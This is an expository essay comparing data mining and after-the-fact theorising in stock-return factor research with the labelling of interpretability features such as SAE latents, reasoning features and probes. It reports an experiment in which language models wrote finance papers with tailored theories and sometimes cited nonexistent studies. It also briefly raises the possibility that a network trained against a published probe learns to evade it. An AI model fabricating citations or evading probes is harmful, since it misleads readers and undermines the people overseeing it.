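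The table shows how much difference a theory could make. The last column gives the t-statistic at which the minimum chance that a factor is false falls to 5%.

| Prior odds against the factor | Chance it is false at t = 2 | At t = 3 | At t = 4 | t needed for 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 12% | 1% | 0.03% | 2.43 |
| 4 to 1 | 35% | 4% | 0.1% | 2.94 |
| 20 to 1 | 73% | 18% | 0.7% | 3.45 |
| 100 to 1 | 93% | 53% | 3% | 3.89 |

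A theory that improves the prior odds that a factor is real from 20 to 1 against to 4 to 1 against lowers the required t-statistic by about half a point, and the theory hardly matters when the t-statistic is already 4.

The formula cannot determine whether a theory deserves that improvement. A researcher who already has a t-statistic of 2.9 has a strong incentive to find the theory convincing. But if theory helps identify better factors, the factors it supports should hold up better in later data, and economists can check whether they do.

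### Published theories against a mining program

In *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022) ran this check. They took 242 variables, nearly all from company accounts, and divided each one, or its yearly change, by each of 65 others. After removing duplicates, they had 29,315 ratios, which they turned into long-short portfolios without considering whether any of them made economic sense.

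For each of 173 published predictors, they then found all the mined ratios with an absolute t-statistic above 2 over the years the original paper used. About 6,000 ratios passed each time. They rescaled every strategy to an average return of 1% a month in those years and compared what the strategies earned afterwards.

In the June 2024 version, the published predictors kept 53% of their original return and the mined ratios kept 51%. The gap is somewhat wider in the December 2025 version, for which the trader Varma, in *The Emperor Has No Alpha*, gives figures of 56% and about 50%. Varma notes that the margins of error overlap.

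The similarity changed little when Chen and colleagues used only mined ratios whose t-statistics were within 10% of the published predictor's and whose returns were within 30%, or when they then dropped any whose returns moved with the published predictor's. Of the two most famous predictors, only momentum beat its matches. After 1991, value earned 0.61% a month, while 163 mined ratios with similar records averaged 0.65%. Momentum earned 0.72%, compared with 0.52% for its 44 matches.

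Chen and colleagues also read each paper and classified its explanation. They counted 105 predictors attributed to mispricing, 34 to risk, and 34 whose papers favored neither. Returns should hold up best after publication for the predictors attributed to risk, because investors who learn that certain stocks are risky should avoid them, which would keep future returns high. Mispricing should instead shrink as investors learn of their mistake.

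The risk-based predictors lost about 66% of their return, compared with 43% for the rest. The extra loss of 23 percentage points has a standard error of 15, so it could be due to chance. But the data are firmly inconsistent with the idea that a risk explanation prevents decay. Having a mathematical model did not protect a predictor's return either. Only 24 predictors had one, and the six with the most elaborate models kept the least of their return on average, though six is too few to support a general rule.

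Predictors without a favoured explanation did slightly better than their mined counterparts. Chen and colleagues suggest this may be because many of the predictors without a favoured explanation use past returns, which the mined accounting ratios leave out.

### Why theory added so little

A short model in the paper separates each predictor's past return into a stable part and a temporary part:

$$\bar r = \mu + \bar\varepsilon.$$

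Only $\mu$ continues after the sample ends, so a theory helps if, among predictors with the same past return, those with a theory have a larger $\mu$. Reducing the number of candidates is not enough, because a theory that excludes good and bad candidates in equal proportion leaves the average quality of the remaining ones unchanged.

The model also covers something Harvey's formula omits, which is whether a factor's return will last. A large t-statistic is good evidence that the factor earned a real return in the past, whatever the theory, but weaker evidence that the return will continue. A correct theory could help predict whether it will, but published theories gave little help with this either.

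The test covers theory as economists practised it in papers published between 1973 and 2016. It cannot separate theories devised before the data were examined from those devised afterwards, because the papers rarely state the order. *AI-Powered (Finance) Scholarship* (Novy-Marx and Velikov, 2025) points out that referees and editors often demand an economic story for a new pattern. If economists wrote many of the 173 explanations to meet that demand, the result provides little evidence about predictions made in advance.

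### What the mining program found

The same result supports data mining, because the mined ratios kept about half of their return when they would have kept none if they were flukes.

Chen and colleagues also ran the mining program on data that ended in 1980, before economists had published most of the predictors. The 20 accounting items with the strongest results all belonged to themes that later became well known, such as investment, share issuance, accruals and earnings surprises. Between 1981 and 2004, the average return on these 20 did not fall.

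Mining works only on some data. Harvey's 2017 address included a deliberately silly exercise that sorted stocks by the first, second and third letters of their ticker symbols. Chen and colleagues recreated it with 3,160 portfolios, and those that passed a t-statistic of 2 later earned about zero. There were roughly a tenth as many ticker portfolios as accounting ratios, so the amount of searching cannot explain why the ticker portfolios did worse. The accounting data contained information about future returns that the tickers lacked.

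Broad economic knowledge still played a part, since somebody had to choose to search accounting data rather than ticker symbols. Varma notes that Benjamin Graham and David Dodd were recommending accounting ratios to investors in 1934. The evidence therefore supports using theory to decide where to search, but gives little support to the detailed explanation given for each result. In the conclusion of a later version of the paper, quoted by the blogger himaginary (2026), Chen and colleagues also warn that the finding may not carry over to other fields, which have different research practices.

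### Theories on demand

The effort of writing an economic story used to limit how many a researcher could produce. Novy-Marx and Velikov removed that limit. They started from the same 29,315 ratios and kept the 17,074 with enough data. Of these, 7,102 had significant returns in the simplest test. That number fell to 640 when the portfolios were built in stricter ways, to 183 after controlling for six known factors, and to 96 after comparison with closely related published anomalies.

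They then gave the statistical results to language models. One model invented names for the ratios, calling current assets divided by a measure of earnings "Operating Liquidity Margin". Another wrote 288 complete papers, three per ratio with a different theory in each. The papers cited real studies and, occasionally, nonexistent ones.

The version published in the *Journal of Economic Literature* covers 95 ratios, with four papers on each. The work took about 12 hours, according to Penn State's *AI can mass-produce finance research papers indistinguishable from human work*. For three of the four papers, Novy-Marx and Velikov told the model which theory to use: that news spreads slowly among investors, that the return reflects companies' production decisions, or that it reflects risks to people's consumption. They let the model choose the theory for the fourth.

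All four papers explain the same past returns, but their theories can imply different future returns. A return caused by slow-spreading news could shrink as investors compete for it, while one that compensates investors for consumption risk should persist. The past returns are not evidence for one theory over another, because the model wrote all of the theories to fit them.

In terms of Harvey's odds, a good theory is evidence for a factor only if real factors are more likely than flukes to have one. If a language model can explain real factors and flukes equally easily, its theory does not change the odds. The experiment does not show how much the ease differs, because all the ratios had passed demanding tests. Asking the model to explain ticker portfolios, or real factors with their results reversed, would give a better idea.

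Some researchers still treat a stated reason as protection against data mining. *Beyond Prompting* (Huang and Fan, 2026) describes an AI agent that invents factors, tests them and revises its search. The agent must give an economic rationale for each factor, and the paper presents this requirement, together with tests on later data, as a safeguard. Tests on later data can protect against data mining, but a rationale adds much less when the system can write one for almost anything.

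### Explaining a result after seeing it

The psychologist Norbert Kerr named this practice HARKing in 1998, for "hypothesizing after the results are known". His definition covers only researchers who present such a hypothesis as though they had held it all along. Kerr worried that they would build theories on the false positives they already had. As *Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated* (2023) points out, he did not argue that the practice creates more of them. A worthless factor has the same chance of passing a test whether somebody explains it before or after.

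*Optimal Post-Hoc Theorizing* (2025) argues that a theory written after the data remains falsifiable as long as researchers later test it on new data. Novy-Marx and Velikov similarly recommend that economists judge a story partly by the new predictions it makes beyond the result it was written to explain. The original result can't test the story, because a story that didn't fit it would never have appeared in the paper.

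Whether an explanation is correct matters more for neural networks than for finance. An investor can profit from a ratio that nobody understands, because the claim is about the ratio's return. The claim about a latent is its label, which describes the text it fires on. If that description is wrong, it can mislead anyone who believes it, even if the latent fires very reliably on some kind of text.

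### Labels that are too broad

In the usual labelling procedure, a second model checks each label on further passages, but researchers' choice of passages weakens this check. The high label scores in random networks showed that a good score can be weaker evidence than it seems.

Suppose a latent fires only on the signature clauses of contracts, and its label is "legal text". A researcher tests the label on 50 passages that activate the latent and 50 random ones that don't. If 1% of random passages are legal text, the label will be right about 99.5% of the time. Now suppose the researcher instead picks 50 inactive passages that resemble the active ones, and 40 of the 50 are legal text. The label wrongly predicts that the latent will fire on those 40, so its accuracy drops to 60%.

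Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, tested explanations on sentences that were similar to the activating ones but did not activate the latent. This exposed biases in existing methods, whose explanations were often too broad and tended to overlook that some latents respond to several unrelated things. To address this, they wrote each explanation as a set of separate components and improved it in steps, exploring several possible revisions as branches of a tree. They report that both changes produced better explanations.

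However, revising a label brings back the problem of fitting. If a researcher narrows "legal text" to "signature clauses" because of a counterexample, that counterexample can no longer test the new label. The researcher has to test it on sentences that played no part in the revision.

### The search for reasoning features

George Ma also led the study of reasoning latents, which applied a more aggressive version of this approach. Modern language models often write out intermediate steps before answering. Several teams had compared these steps with ordinary text, found latents that were much more active on the steps, and called them reasoning features. Ma and colleagues asked whether these latents track reasoning or just the way people and models write when they reason.

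They defined a genuine reasoning feature as one that fires much more on reasoning than on other text, does not fire on ordinary text that contains phrases such as "therefore", and keeps firing when the reasoning is reworded.

Ma and colleagues studied 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset. For each, they ranked the latents by how much their strongest activation differed between the two kinds of text, measured in standard deviations, and kept the top 100. The average difference for these latents was between 0.7 and 1.0 in the main experiments, so they looked like good candidates by the usual ranking.

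In the first test, the researchers inserted a few words from reasoning text into ordinary web text. For each latent, they found the tokens that activated it most strongly, then put three of them at the beginning of the passage, spread them through it, or replaced existing words with them. They also tried short phrases, and tokens together with the words that usually came before them. Between 45% and 90% of the candidate latents responded.

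That range includes weak responses, because a latent counted if its average activation rose by at least 0.2 standard deviations under any one of these methods. In the 14 combinations in the main results, between 23% and 66% of the candidates had a large response of at least 0.8 standard deviations, so those latents can clearly fire without reasoning.

Ma and colleagues then tested up to 20 of the latents that had not responded from each of those 14 combinations. They gave a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, the passages that activated each latent most strongly and asked it to guess what the latent detected. Gemini then wrote text without reasoning that should activate the latent if the guess was right, and paraphrases of real reasoning that should leave it inactive. Text without reasoning counted as a counterexample if it reached half of the latent's highest activation on the original reasoning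 passages, and a paraphrase counted if it stayed below 5% of that level. Gemini had up to ten rounds and could stop once it had three of each.

None of the 248 latents passed, and the model's verdict was high-confidence for 236 of them. Many activated on openings such as "Let's break down" or "I need to figure out", and others on the formal style of phrases like "We are given".

This is strong evidence that the labels were too ambitious, but with zero out of 248 passing, it is unclear whether any latent could pass. A program that keeps writing texts until it finds six failures is itself running a search, and even a latent that detected reasoning correctly 99% of the time would have some failures for it to find. The procedure shows that counterexamples exist but gives little information about how common they are. Applying it to latents with a well-established meaning would show how often a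 good label survives. Reporting the failure rate across a fixed set of new paraphrases would also help.

### Why a sparse dictionary might prefer "wait"

Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to expect this result. They model an activation during reasoning as

$$h = a v_1 + b g,$$

where $v_1$ is the direction of a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", and $g$ is everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to another, spread at random over $k-1$ other directions. The variation has a total size of about $b$, so its typical size along each direction is only $b/\sqrt{k-1}$.

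In this model, the SAE's sparsity penalty removes any component smaller than a cutoff of $\lambda/2$. With $b = 1$ and a cutoff of 0.3, if the variation covers four directions, each component is typically about 0.5, and 55% of them exceed the cutoff. If it covers 100 directions, each is typically about 0.1, and only 0.3% do. The cue remains in both cases if $a$ is larger than the cutoff.

The model assumes a perfect dictionary and ignores how training finds one, and Ma and colleagues treat it as motivation for their experiments. It still suggests that reasoning could be present in the activations without any single latent representing it. They accept this possibility and also that a latent might mix a verbal cue with some aspect of reasoning. Their negative result therefore concerns labels on individual latents and does not show that language models lack internal representations of reasoning.

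They also tried steering, which means adding a latent's direction to the activations while the model runs. They steered one model with its three top-ranked latents and measured the model's accuracy on AIME (a mathematics competition) and GPQA (difficult multiple-choice science questions).

| Latent steered | AIME, before | AIME, after | GPQA, before | GPQA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 26.7% | 20.0% | 37.9% | 13.6% |
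| Second | 26.7% | 10.0% | 37.9% | 20.2% |
| Third | 26.7% | 26.7% | 37.9% | 33.3% |

The abstract describes these as "minimal changes", which fits only the third latent. The large fall from 37.9% to 13.6% takes the model well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, which suggests that steering disrupted its answers in general. Steering strongly in a random direction might do the same, so the experiment offers little evidence either way about reasoning.

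### Predictions made beforehand

A label chosen to fit the passages that activate a latent most strongly resembles a theory written to explain a factor found by data mining, since both were chosen because they fit. A researcher can test the label by fixing it and predicting which new texts should activate the latent and which should not, then running the network to see whether the predictions fail.

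The most useful texts for choosing between rival labels are those on which the labels make different predictions. Suppose one researcher thinks a latent represents self-correction and another thinks it detects the word "wait". Both labels make the same prediction on most worked solutions to mathematics problems, so another thousand solutions would hardly help to choose between them. The predictions differ on "Wait for the bus by the library", which involves no self-correction, and on "That can't be right, because the total must be even", which doesn't contain "wait".

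Harvey's arithmetic shows how quickly such texts can shift the odds between the two labels. Suppose the latent has a 90% chance of firing on the second kind of sentence if the self-correction label is right, and a 10% chance if the "wait" label is right. Each independent sentence on which it fires multiplies the odds in favour of self-correction by nine, so two would turn odds of 20 to 1 against into about 4 to 1 in favour. An economist with rival theories of a factor might need decades of new returns for evidence that strong, while an interpretability researcher can write the sentences in a few minutes.

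## What happens to factors and features on new data

Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann compared published predictors with mined ratios and found that the published predictors kept about half of their original return in later data. Other teams report similar falls but disagree about the cause.

### The fall before publication and the fall after it

In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) followed 97 predictors from 80 studies until 2013, using long-short portfolios of the top and bottom fifths of stocks. They divided each predictor's history into three periods.

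| Period | Average length | Average monthly return |
|---|---|---|
| The years the original paper studied | 323 months | 0.582% |
| From the end of those data to publication | 56 months | 0.402% |
| After publication | 156 months | 0.264% |

The middle period, between the end of the original data and the paper's publication, makes it possible to separate two causes of lower returns. Luck in the original data no longer helps, and most investors have not yet heard of the predictor. A fall in this period should therefore come mainly from statistical bias, the amount by which searching and selective publication had inflated the original return. The obvious explanation for a further fall after publication is that investors read the paper and bought the favoured stocks, which raised their prices and lowered their later returns.

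The predictors' raw average returns fall by 31% after the original sample ends and by a total of 55% after publication. McLean and Pontiff prefer a regression that compares each predictor with its own earlier average, which gives 26% and 58%. They attribute the 32-percentage-point difference to trading on published research. Because some investors see working papers years before publication, they treat the 26% as an upper limit on statistical bias and the 32 points as a lower limit on the effect of trading.

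Other results support the trading explanation. After publication, a predictor's returns moved more closely with those of other published predictors and less closely with those of predictors not yet published. Returns after publication were also lower for predictors that relied on large, easily traded stocks. Luck in the original sample would not explain either pattern. The fall after publication was still 53% when McLean and Pontiff compared predictors within the same month, which removes any decline shared by published and unpublished predictors, such as one caused by cheaper trading.

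The 26% estimate is much less certain because the middle period is short. Chen and Zimmermann (2022), in *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research*, put its standard error at about 10 percentage points, so bias could explain anywhere from almost none to nearly half of the original return.

### Twelve points of bias and 38 of real change

Chen and Zimmermann get a more precise estimate by applying the kind of shrinkage that Jensen and colleagues used to the t-statistics themselves. If the true returns of all the ideas researchers try, measured in standard errors, follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, an observed t-statistic shrinks to

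$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{1+\sigma^2}\right) t.$$

The t-statistics of 207 published predictors fit a $\sigma$ of about 3, which implies that luck inflated the published results by only 10%. More elaborate models from three teams, including Chen and Zimmermann, give 10% to 15%, and Chen and Zimmermann settle on about 12%. Returns long after the original samples are roughly 50% lower than in those samples, so they attribute the other 38 percentage points of the drop to a real change in expected returns.

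The timing of the fall supports them. A predictor's return in one month is almost unrelated to its return in the next, so the effect of luck should vanish within months. But the average return over the previous three years was down by about 25% three years after the original data ended, 40% after five years and 50% after ten. McLean and Pontiff also found virtually no fall in the first 12 months, which is hard to reconcile with a large bias, though they warn that estimates over such short periods are noisy.

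A real change in returns can have causes other than investors reading journals. Chen and Zimmermann note that returns are also about half as large outside the United States and similarly weak in the years before the original samples began. Nobody could have traded on a paper decades before it was written, so the weak early returns must reflect either different market conditions, as Chen and Zimmermann believe, or a bias larger than 12 points.

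### Which factors decay most

Falck, Rej and Thesmar (2021), in *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, rebuilt 72 factors and kept the 60 with a Sharpe ratio of at least 0.3 in the original data. They divided each factor's Sharpe ratio after publication by its original one. The median of this "discount ratio" was 0.55. They then looked for characteristics, measurable before publication, that would predict which factors lost the most.

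| Used to predict the discount ratio | Share of the variation explained |
|---|---|
| Year of publication | 30% |
| Signs of overfitting | 15% |
| Ease of trading | 11% |
| Year and overfitting | 45% |
| All three | 47% |

The best signs of overfitting were a complicated formula and a heavy dependence on a few observations. Falck and colleagues measured this dependence by removing the 0.1% of observations that had helped a factor most and recalculating its Sharpe ratio. Factors whose Sharpe ratios fell sharply tended to do badly after publication. A t-statistic below 3, the threshold that Harvey and colleagues recommended, barely predicted performance after publication.

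Publication year was the best single predictor, with the ratio falling by about 0.05 for each later year. As Falck and colleagues acknowledge, this fits both overfitting and trading, since later researchers may have searched harder for the few factors that remained, and later papers also met a larger hedge fund industry. They also observe that performance drops quickly, starting about a year and a half before publication, and suggest that this may be too fast for trading to explain. Overfitting doesn't easily explain the starting point either, because performance due to luck should disappear when the original data end. In McLean and Pontiff's sample, the data ended almost five years before publication, whereas working papers circulate about a year and a half before publication.

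These results conflict less than they seem to, because Falck and colleagues explain why some factors' returns fell more than others, while Chen and Zimmermann explain the average fall. If trading took a third of the return from every factor, it would account for most of the average fall but none of the differences between factors. How easily a factor can be traded would then not predict how much its return fell. The remaining dispute is over the size of the bias, and Falck and colleagues do not estimate how much of the average fall comes from overfitting.

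### Returns up to 2023

Gonçalves, Loudis and Ogden (2025), in *Out-of-Sample Alphas Post-Publication*, extend the record to December 2023, using 177 factors. The average alpha is much smaller after publication than before but still clearly positive, with a t-statistic of 9.4.

Gonçalves and colleagues argue that investors could not have earned the alpha usually measured for factors after publication. An investor who adds a factor to a holding of the whole market has to decide how much of it to buy. The usual calculation of alpha implicitly uses the best mixture for the period being measured, which nobody knows until the period is over. When Gonçalves and colleagues fixed the mixture using only data from before publication, the average alpha was close to zero, with a t-statistic of 0.4, and 47% of the factors had a negative alpha. The median factor's best share of the portfolio was 62% before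 publication but only 36% afterwards, so investors who relied on the earlier data would usually have bought too much.

Investors can still do well on new data if they combine many factors and hold less of each than would have been best on past data. But a factor can keep working on new data and still be of little use to someone who has to commit to the details in advance. Probes have the same problem. Suppose that positive film reviews average +2 along a probe's direction and negative ones average −2, so the researcher sets the dividing line at zero. On product reviews the averages are +5 and +1. The direction separates the two groups just as well, but the old dividing line labels nearly every review positive. If the researcher moves the line after seeing the product reviews, the reported accuracy will be higher than users of the original probe would have gotten.

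### What counts as new data for a network

Investors can erode a published factor's returns by trading on it, but publishing a feature does not change the network it was found in. If the feature scores worse on new inputs, the likely causes are selection bias in the original search, a change in the kind of input, or a label that was wrong from the start. Publication could affect only a later network, for instance if its developers used a published probe as a training target and the network learned to evade it.

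Researchers can also test a finding on a different network. The table lists five kinds of new data and their loose analogues in finance.

| New data | What stays the same | What a fall suggests | Nearest counterpart in finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| New texts from the same source | The network and the kind of text | The search picked a lucky candidate | The months just after the original data end |
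| New kinds of text | The network | The label is wrong or too broad, or the concept looks different here | The same market under new conditions |
| A retrained network | The architecture and training data | The feature was an accident of one training run | None, since nobody can rerun history |
| A fine-tuned successor | Most of what the network learned | Further training moved or removed the feature | The same market after investors adapt |
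| A different model family | Perhaps the task and training data | The feature depends on the architecture | Foreign stock markets |

### New texts from the same source

Testing on fresh texts from the same source isolates the effect of selection better than any test available in finance, because early readers of a finance paper may trade on its findings before publication. Chen and Zimmermann's formula gives a rough estimate of the effect's expected size, although applying it to latents is an extrapolation.

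Suppose the true correlations between latents and a label have a standard deviation of 0.05 across a dictionary. With 4,096 texts, the standard error of a correlation is about 0.016, so $\sigma$ is 3.2 and selection inflates the results by about 9%, much as in finance. With 100,000 texts, $\sigma$ rises to about 16 and the inflation falls to 0.4%. A bell curve is a poor description of real dictionaries, which probably have many latents with almost no correlation and a few with a strong one, and texts from one source are often related to one another. Even so, a finding based on plenty of text should lose very little on fresh text of the same kind. If it loses a lot on another kind of text, that is probably not because of luck.

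### One neuron with three meanings

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) reports the best-known failure on new kinds of text. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues ran about 625,000 sentences through BERT and read the ten that most strongly activated each neuron they examined in its last layer. Among questions from Quora, neuron 221 responded to those about the meaning of songs. On one set of Wikipedia passages, it responded to historical events, or perhaps to sentences that begin with a date. On novels, its top sentences included several in which a character takes an object out of a bag or pocket.

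Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four collections of text, though each interpretation was convincing by itself. Random directions looked just as meaningful as neurons. Two annotators both saw a pattern in 20 of 25 cases for neurons, 27 of 33 for random directions, and only 4 of 29 for random sets of sentences.

The researchers trace the illusion partly to the way BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, and each collection occupies its own region of the activation space. The sentences furthest along any direction, even a random one, therefore tend to be neighbours and have something in common. In another collection, the furthest sentences come from a different region, so what they have in common can differ. A few unusual sentences also account for many of the top activations. In the Quora collection, the 1% of sentences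 furthest from the rest supplied 48% of them. Some factors similarly depended on a few observations, but the illusion persisted after the researchers removed the unusual sentences.

Some patterns did hold across collections of sentences. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted the sentences in each of four collections into five groups by how strongly they activated a neuron, then checked whether a given word's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. Within a single collection, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs passed this test, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% passed in all four, but that is more than the roughly 0.5% expected if the collections had nothing in common, which suggests that a minority of these associations are general.

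*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons which promote one particular next word are less prone to the illusion, and notes that its example texts for each neuron came from at least two collections. Mixing collections helps, but testing a label on each collection separately is a stricter check, because a label can fit the mixture well and still fail on one collection.

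The problem also occurs in models other than BERT, and it affects what features do as well as how they are labelled. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues cite work from 2024 and 2025 in which features that influenced a model's behaviour on one kind of data did not do so on another. In one of these studies, Connor Kissane and colleagues examined the direction associated with refusing requests and concluded that SAEs depend heavily on their training data.

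### Predicting what retrained networks will do

A label for neuron 221 in BERT can't be carried over to neuron 221 in a retrained copy, because neurons end up with different roles each time the model is trained. To test a finding on retrained networks, researchers have to describe it without referring to a particular neuron or vector. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) did this with 270 small transformers.

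The 270 networks were trained to accept or reject strings of brackets. Every training string labeled "accept" had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was properly nested, like "(())()". Every string labeled "reject" had unequal numbers. A network could therefore succeed by counting brackets or by checking how they nest, and all the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind.

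Strings such as "))((" have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are not properly nested, so a network's response to them shows which rule it follows. Of the 270 networks, 66 accepted every such string, as a counting rule would, 28 rejected at least 90% of them, and the rest fell in between. In the most extreme case, changing only the random seed changed the share of rejections by more than 90 percentage points. Networks that are indistinguishable on familiar data can behave in opposite ways on new data.

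Li and colleagues tried to predict each network's rule from its attention heads, using only familiar strings. They looked for heads that distinguish the places where a string has closed more brackets than it has opened, since a properly nested string has no such places. A head qualified if it did this on at least 80% of the relevant strings. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a qualifying head mostly rejected the badly nested strings. About a third of the networks that mostly rejected these strings had no qualifying head.

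They then tested three ways of predicting the behaviour of networks they had not used to fit the predictor. The scores measure how well each method ranks networks that follow the nesting rule above those that don't, and 0.5 is again chance.

| Prediction based on | New networks, familiar settings | New networks, unfamiliar settings |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a qualifying head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
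| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The settings were the number of layers and the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The baseline also included the number of heads per layer. When the new networks had the same depth and weight decay as networks already studied, this baseline predicted the rule better than anything inside the network. The heads improved on the baseline only for settings that the predictor had never seen. Leaving out the last column would have hidden this improvement, and leaving out the last row would have made the heads look more useful than they were.

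A second experiment gave weaker results. Li and colleagues examined 79 language models that turn English statements into questions, and looked for a head that attends to the main verb's auxiliary, such as "does". Of the models with this head, 76% generalised according to grammatical structure. Their figures imply that about 67% of all 79 models did, so models with the head were only slightly more likely than average to generalise this way.

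Descriptions of single heads were also less stable than predictions about whole networks. Heads that qualified still did so on the badly nested strings 77% of the time, and a quarter of the heads of the most common type reversed which places they attended to. Ablation results did not transfer well either. Flattening all the attention patterns lowered accuracy by 0.6% on familiar strings but substantially changed behaviour on the new ones, and the two effects correlated at only 0.24.

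Some mechanisms may be invisible until the data change. Of the 30 one-layer networks trained without weight decay, 18 judged the badly nested strings by their first bracket alone. They could not have used this shortcut on familiar strings, because it would have made them accept about half of the strings they should reject.

### Successors and other model families

A fine-tuned successor starts from the original network's weights, so a researcher can apply the old direction to it unchanged. If the score falls, training a new probe on the successor helps to show why. If the new probe succeeds, the successor still encodes the information, but in a different direction. If the new probe also fails, the successor may have lost the information or may encode it in a form that a simple probe cannot read.

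Kissane and colleagues reported in 2024 that SAEs trained on a base language model usually reconstruct the activations of its chat version well, though one small Gemma model was an exception. This is encouraging for reusing dictionaries, but it does not establish that each latent kept its meaning, because dictionaries with partly random directions also reconstructed activations fairly well in Korznikov and colleagues' tests.

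Between model families, even the number of dimensions can differ, and only the description or the procedure can be reused. Li and colleagues trained LSTMs, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time, on the same bracket task. Every LSTM rejected more than 60% of the badly nested strings, while 24% of the transformers rejected none. The training data alone did not determine the rule the models learned, so a finding about one family may not hold for another trained on the same data.

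Economists face a similar problem when they test a factor in foreign markets. In eight such markets, the discount ratios that Falck and colleagues calculated averaged only 0.11. But those markets have fewer stocks, and a portfolio of fewer stocks has a lower Sharpe ratio even if the factor works equally well. One correction for this raised the average to 0.41 and another to 0.73. Estimates of how much a finding decays therefore depend on the score one could reasonably expect in the new setting.

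### A decay ratio

The discount ratio compares scores with zero, whereas probes and labels need a null such as chance or a random network. A natural extension is

$$\text{decay ratio} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{null score on the new data}}{\text{original score} - \text{null score on the original data}}.$$

A ratio of 1 means that the finding kept its whole advantage over the null, and a ratio of 0 means that it kept none. For McLean and Pontiff's predictors, with a null of zero, the ratio is 0.74 before publication and 0.42 after it. For Li and colleagues' attention heads, moving from familiar to unfamiliar settings gives

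$$\frac{0.73 - 0.5}{0.85 - 0.5} = 0.66.$$

For the training settings alone, the ratio is 0.04/0.45, or 0.09. These values are rough because only six groups of unfamiliar settings contained both kinds of network and could be scored.

The choice of null can reverse the conclusion. Suppose a sentiment probe scores 0.90 on film reviews and 0.80 on product reviews. The ratio is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75, against a null of 0.5. Now suppose probes on random networks score 0.70 on the film reviews and 0.75 on the product reviews, because the wording of the product reviews makes sentiment easier to detect. The ratio is only 0.05/0.20, or 0.25, against that null. The probe still detects sentiment fairly well, but it has lost most of the advantage that came from training the network.

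The ratio is also unreliable when the original advantage was small. If a probe scored 0.55 against a null of 0.50 and now scores 0.53, the ratio is 0.6, but an error of 0.02 in the new score alone would change the ratio to 0.2 or 1.0. Reporting the scores and their margins of error alongside the ratio lets readers see this uncertainty.

Two ratios can separate the effect of selection on a feature from the effect of a later change, as McLean and Pontiff's middle period did for factors. Suppose a probe scores 0.90 on the texts used to select it, 0.88 on fresh texts from the same source, and 0.70 on a new kind of text, against a null of 0.50 throughout. The ratios of its new advantage over the null to its original advantage are 0.95 and 0.50, so the probe lost 5% of that original advantage to selection and another 45% to the change of text. If a fresh probe trained on the new kind of text scores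 0.90 on further examples, the network still carries the information there, and the original direction captured only part of it.

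## Duplicate factors and features that depend on the random seed

A finding can hold up on new data and still duplicate an earlier one. A factor that ranks stocks by cash flow relative to price may earn a positive return for years, but it holds mostly the same cheap stocks as the value factor. SAE latents can also duplicate one another. Unlike factors, some latents may also be replaced by different ones when the SAE is retrained with a different random seed.

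### What a new factor adds to the known ones

Economists check for duplicates with a spanning regression, which extends the alpha test to several known factors at once:

$$f_{\text{new},t} = \alpha + \beta_1 f_{1,t} + \dots + \beta_K f_{K,t} + \varepsilon_t.$$

The betas give the mixture of known factors that best tracks the new one from month to month. The intercept is the new factor's alpha. If it is zero, the known factors "span" the new one, and an investor could have earned the same average return without it.

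Suppose a factor built on a new measure of cheapness earned an average of 0.45% a month over the 342 months in Hasler's reconstruction of HML, with a monthly standard deviation of 2.5%. Its t-statistic is 3.3, which is above Harvey and colleagues' threshold of 3.0. If its beta on HML is 0.9, HML's own return of 0.39% accounts for 0.35 percentage points of the 0.45. The remaining alpha of 0.10% has a t-statistic of about 1.8.

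The answer depends on which known factors go into the regression, and a few hundred months of data cannot support hundreds of them. Researchers often let LASSO choose. This is a regression with a penalty on large coefficients, which sets most of them to zero. But LASSO can drop a factor that matters. The resulting bias in the new factor's coefficient is roughly

$$\text{effect of the omitted factor on returns} \times \text{its similarity to the new factor}.$$

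A single LASSO selects factors only by their effect on returns, so it can drop a known factor that has a modest effect but closely resembles the new one. The new factor's estimated effect then includes the dropped factor's effect.

The double selection method in *Taming the Factor Zoo* (Feng, Giglio and Xiu, 2020) guards against duplicate factors. It compares stock portfolios by their exposure to each factor, meaning how closely their returns move with it.

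1. One LASSO selects the known factors whose exposures help to explain the portfolios' average returns.
2. A second LASSO selects the known factors whose exposures help to explain exposure to the new factor.
3. An ordinary regression explains average returns using the new factor and every known factor selected in either step. The test is whether the new factor's coefficient differs from zero.

A known factor is now left out only if both terms in the product are small, so the bias is small too. Most of the recent factors that Feng and colleagues tested were redundant, but a few, such as profitability, added explanatory power to the hundreds before them. The paper's estimates were also stable, while the set of factors chosen by a single LASSO was not.

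### Why 132 of 153 factors can be redundant

An insignificant alpha does not prove that a factor is redundant, because the factor's record may be too short. In *Factors or Fake?*, Chib, Xiao and Zhao (2025) reverse the test, so that a discovery means finding that other factors span the candidate. They apply it to Jensen and colleagues' 153 American factors, using returns from 1995 to 2024.

Chib and colleagues used a benchmark of six factors: the market, size, value, profitability, investment and momentum. Adding one candidate makes seven, and there are 127 ways to divide seven factors into an independent group and a remainder that the group spans. They gave each division the same prior probability, updated it with the data, and added up the probabilities of the divisions in which the candidate was redundant. They accepted as many candidates as they could while keeping the expected share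 of mistakes at or below 20%. Then they tested the remaining candidates in pairs, in threes, and so on.

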